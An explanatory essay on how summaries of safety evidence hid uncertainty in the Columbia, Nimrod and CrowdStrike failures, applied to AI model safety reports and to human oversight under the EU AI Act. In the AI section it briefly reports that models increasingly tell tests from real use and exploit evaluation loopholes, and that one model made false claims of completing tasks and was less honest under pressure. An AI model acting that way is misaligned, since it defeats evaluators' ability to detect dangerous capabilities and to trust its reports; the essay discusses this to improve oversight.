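About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers had analysed the strike and managers had accepted that it was not a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs how they reached that conclusion.

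The engineers used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Its test data came from foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. Later analysis put the ratio at 400.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. Similar equations predicted that the foam could also penetrate the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing if it struck at an angle of more than 15 degrees. The engineers discounted this warning because Crater normally overestimated damage and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Nobody had tested whether this reasoning held for such a large piece of foam.

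| Stage | What it conveyed |
|---|---|
| Crater's result | Damage deeper than the tile |
| Engineers' slide | A title about "conservatism", with the size gap at the bottom |
| Engineers' briefing, 24 January, 7 a.m. | Five damage scenarios, with warnings about uncertainty |
| Managers' meeting, 8 a.m. | A spoken summary without the charts |
| Official minutes of that meeting | Nothing about the strike |

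The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, but a hurried reader could take the title to mean that the tiles were safer than the tests suggested. In an analysis that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed, Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested that "Irrelevance of Two Models" would have been a more appropriate conclusion. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board.

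An hour after the engineers' briefing, Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarized it for the managers. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and said the engineers saw no safety issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated this as "no issue for this mission", and McCormack agreed. Her version left out that the analysis was unfinished and covered only certain cases. No one asked a technical question or requested a written paper.

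The summary probably confirmed what the managers already believed. A tile expert had told them that the damage would only need repairs after landing. The day before the meeting, a flight director had emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Managers had also turned down requests for photographs of the wing in orbit. The engineers considered adding a slide about the photographs to their briefing, but didn't. According to the Board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

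On 27 January, a manager asked several engineers whether they all agreed that there was no safety issue. They agreed, although they knew that most of their colleagues still wanted the photographs. Asking what they would still like to know might have produced a more useful answer.

A better slide about the tiles might not have saved the crew, because the fatal hole was in one of the carbon panels. McCormack mentioned the panels only briefly, and the Board found that neither briefing properly addressed damage to them, an omission that correcting the tile slide would not have revealed.

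The Board concluded that the engineers should have presented a numerical range of uncertainty and that managers should have demanded one. It also described how information gets "rolled-up" as it passes up an organisation, until weak warnings disappear. This had happened before Columbia took off. Foam had struck another shuttle two flights earlier, and reviewers cleared the next flight by restating old assessments. Ham later called that reasoning "lousy", and the Board described it as rubber-stamped. Because that flight landed safely, the strike did not come up at Columbia's readiness review.

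Waivers had also become routine. The shuttle programme listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review. A summary that counts waived items as resolved would hide such a backlog.

### Nimrod: an unfinished safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It lists the possible hazards, with an assessment of each and an explanation of how to control it. An approver who accepts a safety case therefore relies on a summary of many separate checks.

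On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel came into contact with a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had not prevented the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team had done the third. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

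BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved it without reading any of them.

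The approvers therefore received a misleading summary and also failed to examine the evidence behind it. Disclosing the open hazards would have corrected the summary but might not have prevented the fire, because the ministry's team later assessed those hazards and wrongly classified the one involved in the fire as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave attributes much of the failure to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In terms of the cost-benefit model, the approvers had little reason to look because they saw little chance of finding a serious fault.

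BAE Systems (2009) expressed deep regret for the deaths and responded that lessons from mistakes in the safety review had already led to improvements.

More documentation would not have solved the problem. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) criticised military safety cases for being long, hard to understand and as detailed on minor hazards as on catastrophic ones. Consultants often wrote them without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Few staff at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. Audits tended to check whether people had followed the process, so a safety case with a poor argument could pass.

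Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". The new name is meant to stop authors from assuming safety and then collecting evidence for it. He also endorsed advice from the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to identify where more work is needed. An approver can question a claim about a particular risk more easily than a general assurance.

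*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives an example of replacing an attractive claim with an accurate one. "All aircrew are qualified" is unlikely to be true, because training units have to fly with trainees. The manual recommends claiming instead that all aircrew are either qualified or being taught by a qualified instructor, which is less impressive but can be supported by the evidence.

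### CrowdStrike: three reasons for confidence with the same gap

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already received it.

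The update contained new patterns for detecting attacks. A program called the Content Validator checked and passed them before release. It was designed on the assumption that CrowdStrike's software on each computer would supply 21 pieces of information to compare with the patterns, but the software supplied only 20. When one of the new patterns required the 21st, the software tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

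CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three apparently separate reasons for releasing the update: a successful stress test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and earlier releases that had worked. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published two weeks later, contains details that show why none of these could reveal the fault.

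| Reason for confidence | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| The stress test passed | The test pattern accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it |
| The validator passed the update | It assumed that the software supplied 21 values |
| Four earlier patterns worked | They also accepted any value in the 21st field |

The tests and earlier releases would have succeeded whether the software supplied 20 values or 21. They therefore provided no evidence about whether this fault was present (a likelihood ratio of 1), and four successful releases were no more informative than one. The automated tests during development had the same weakness, because all 12 of their fixed cases accepted any value in the 21st field.

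A useful summary would have highlighted what was new: "Validator passed. This is the first update to use field 21, and no test has used a specific value in that field." A program could generate such a warning by comparing each update with previous tests and releases. An approver could then ask for one more test without knowing that the software had a fault.

CrowdStrike's reviews show that the company did less testing partly because it trusted a check. It put changes to its main software through several kinds of test, then released them to its own staff, early adopters and finally other customers. It treated the patterns as configuration data instead of code, and sent them out without these stages. The reviews don't describe anyone reading a particular summary, so they can't show whether anyone approved the release without scrutiny.

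Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's software had a similar limit. The programme tests each new version with the pattern files that exist at the time, so a certificate issued in the spring could not cover a file written in July, even though the software's version number had not changed.

CrowdStrike responded with six groups of changes, including correcting the number of values, adding a test for every field and releasing new patterns in stages. Staged release is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the validator being right. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped there, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

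### The problem of hindsight

These accounts show what people wrote and omitted, but they are weaker evidence about what caused each disaster. Anyone reading the Columbia slide now knows that the line about the size of the foam matters, but the engineers and managers had to pick it out from other technical information without knowing the outcome. A fairer test would show engineers similar slides from safe and unsafe flights, without telling them which was which, and compare different layouts.

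Inquiries also lack a comparison group. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called NASA's use of slides in place of technical papers "endemic". If nearly every briefing used slides, investigators would expect to find them before an accident even if slides did no harm. To estimate the effect of slides, researchers would need to compare how often bad decisions followed briefings with slides and how often they followed written papers.

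Uneventful cases can be informative too. Four CrowdStrike patterns had passed through the same flawed process without crashing a computer, and shuttles had survived earlier foam strikes. People treated these outcomes as signs of safety, although some may have been luck. An organisation that investigates only disasters will not examine such cases. The online shop could review a random sample of successful releases each quarter and ask whether the checks would have caught a serious fault if one had been present.

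Each accident also had several causes. CrowdStrike's missing test mattered only because its software did not check the length of a list. Haddon-Cave identified seven factors in the loss of the Nimrod, from design decisions in the 1960s to budget cuts. He nevertheless concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, since such a case would probably have identified the hot pipe, but it is less certain because the ministry later misjudged that hazard.

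The investigators' independence also matters. Official inquiries examined Columbia and the Nimrod, whereas CrowdStrike wrote both accounts of its own failure. The company's technical explanation is detailed enough for outside experts to assess, but it had an interest in how readers judged its decisions.

### Safety reports on AI models

AI developers also condense many tests into a report before they release a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such practices are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. Developers therefore have considerable freedom over what they report, and usually have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

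Some AI developers have handled uncertainty in the opposite way to Columbia's managers. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards, without waiting for proof of danger. Summarizing their test results as "no proven danger" would have been accurate but would have hidden the reason for the safeguards.

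Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may fail to detect dangerous capabilities before release. As with the foam tests, a result may not apply under different conditions. If an outside evaluator declines to assess a model because the tests would be unreliable, the report should list this as "no result". Omitting it would have the same effect as omitting a skipped check from a release summary.

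*MASSC Issue 3* requires anyone writing a safety case to define four things before claiming that an aircraft is acceptably safe. Although the manual wasn't written for AI, all four have equivalents for an AI model.

| What the manual requires | Equivalent question about an AI model |
|---|---|
| The exact aircraft, including modifications | Which version did evaluators test, and with which tools and safeguards? |
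| The meaning of "acceptably safe" | Which results would have stopped the release, and who decided this? |
| The type of operation | Which uses do the tests cover? |
| The operating environment | How closely did the tests resemble real use, and could the model recognise them? |

These definitions help readers see when an old conclusion no longer applies. If a developer tests a model without internet access and then adds that access, the earlier results may not cover the new product. The CrowdStrike certificate had the same limitation, because the pattern files could change after the tests.

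A report also needs to count the evaluations that were inconclusive or did not run. "Five evaluations found no dangerous capability, one was inconclusive and two did not run" is much more informative than "No dangerous capabilities found". Some evaluations may also be too easy to measure everything a model can do. If a model answers every question correctly, the report should treat the score as a minimum estimate of its capability.

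Summaries should report improvements and declines separately. If Anthropic's September 2026 system card had reported only that the model made fewer false claims of having completed tasks, readers would not have learned that it was less honest under pressure.

Readers also need to know who received the full report and who had the power to stop the release. At NASA, the engineers who heard the warnings about uncertainty did not make the decision. An AI developer could have the same problem if its evaluators write a careful report but its executives receive only a few slides. To be more useful than QinetiQ was, an outside reviewer would have to read the underlying results and be able to publish a disagreement.

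### What the EU's AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in education or asylum decisions. Providers, the organisations that develop a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must also enable those people "to remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

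Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division doesn't match the causes of the problem. The provider has the duty to enable awareness, but over-reliance happens at the deployer, where workload and working conditions also affect it. For example, a hospital could buy a system with excellent warnings and then give its staff 20 seconds per case.

A provider could make people aware of automation bias and still not prevent most of the errors it causes. In Skitka's flight simulator study, training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

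People also need the authority to act on what they notice. The EDPS describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The EDPS suggests that if people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it makes the decisions automatically and design the oversight to match. This would prevent the organisation from treating a person's signature as a safeguard without checking what that person contributes.

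The awareness duty will be difficult to enforce because, to prove that someone over-relied on a system, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is often hard or impossible to establish. They recommend that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on automation bias and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

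Planting faults could supply some of the missing evidence, because the right decision is known in advance. If a benefits office plants 50 wrong recommendations and its staff accept 45, the office has evidence that its oversight is not working, even if all the staff have completed a course on automation bias.
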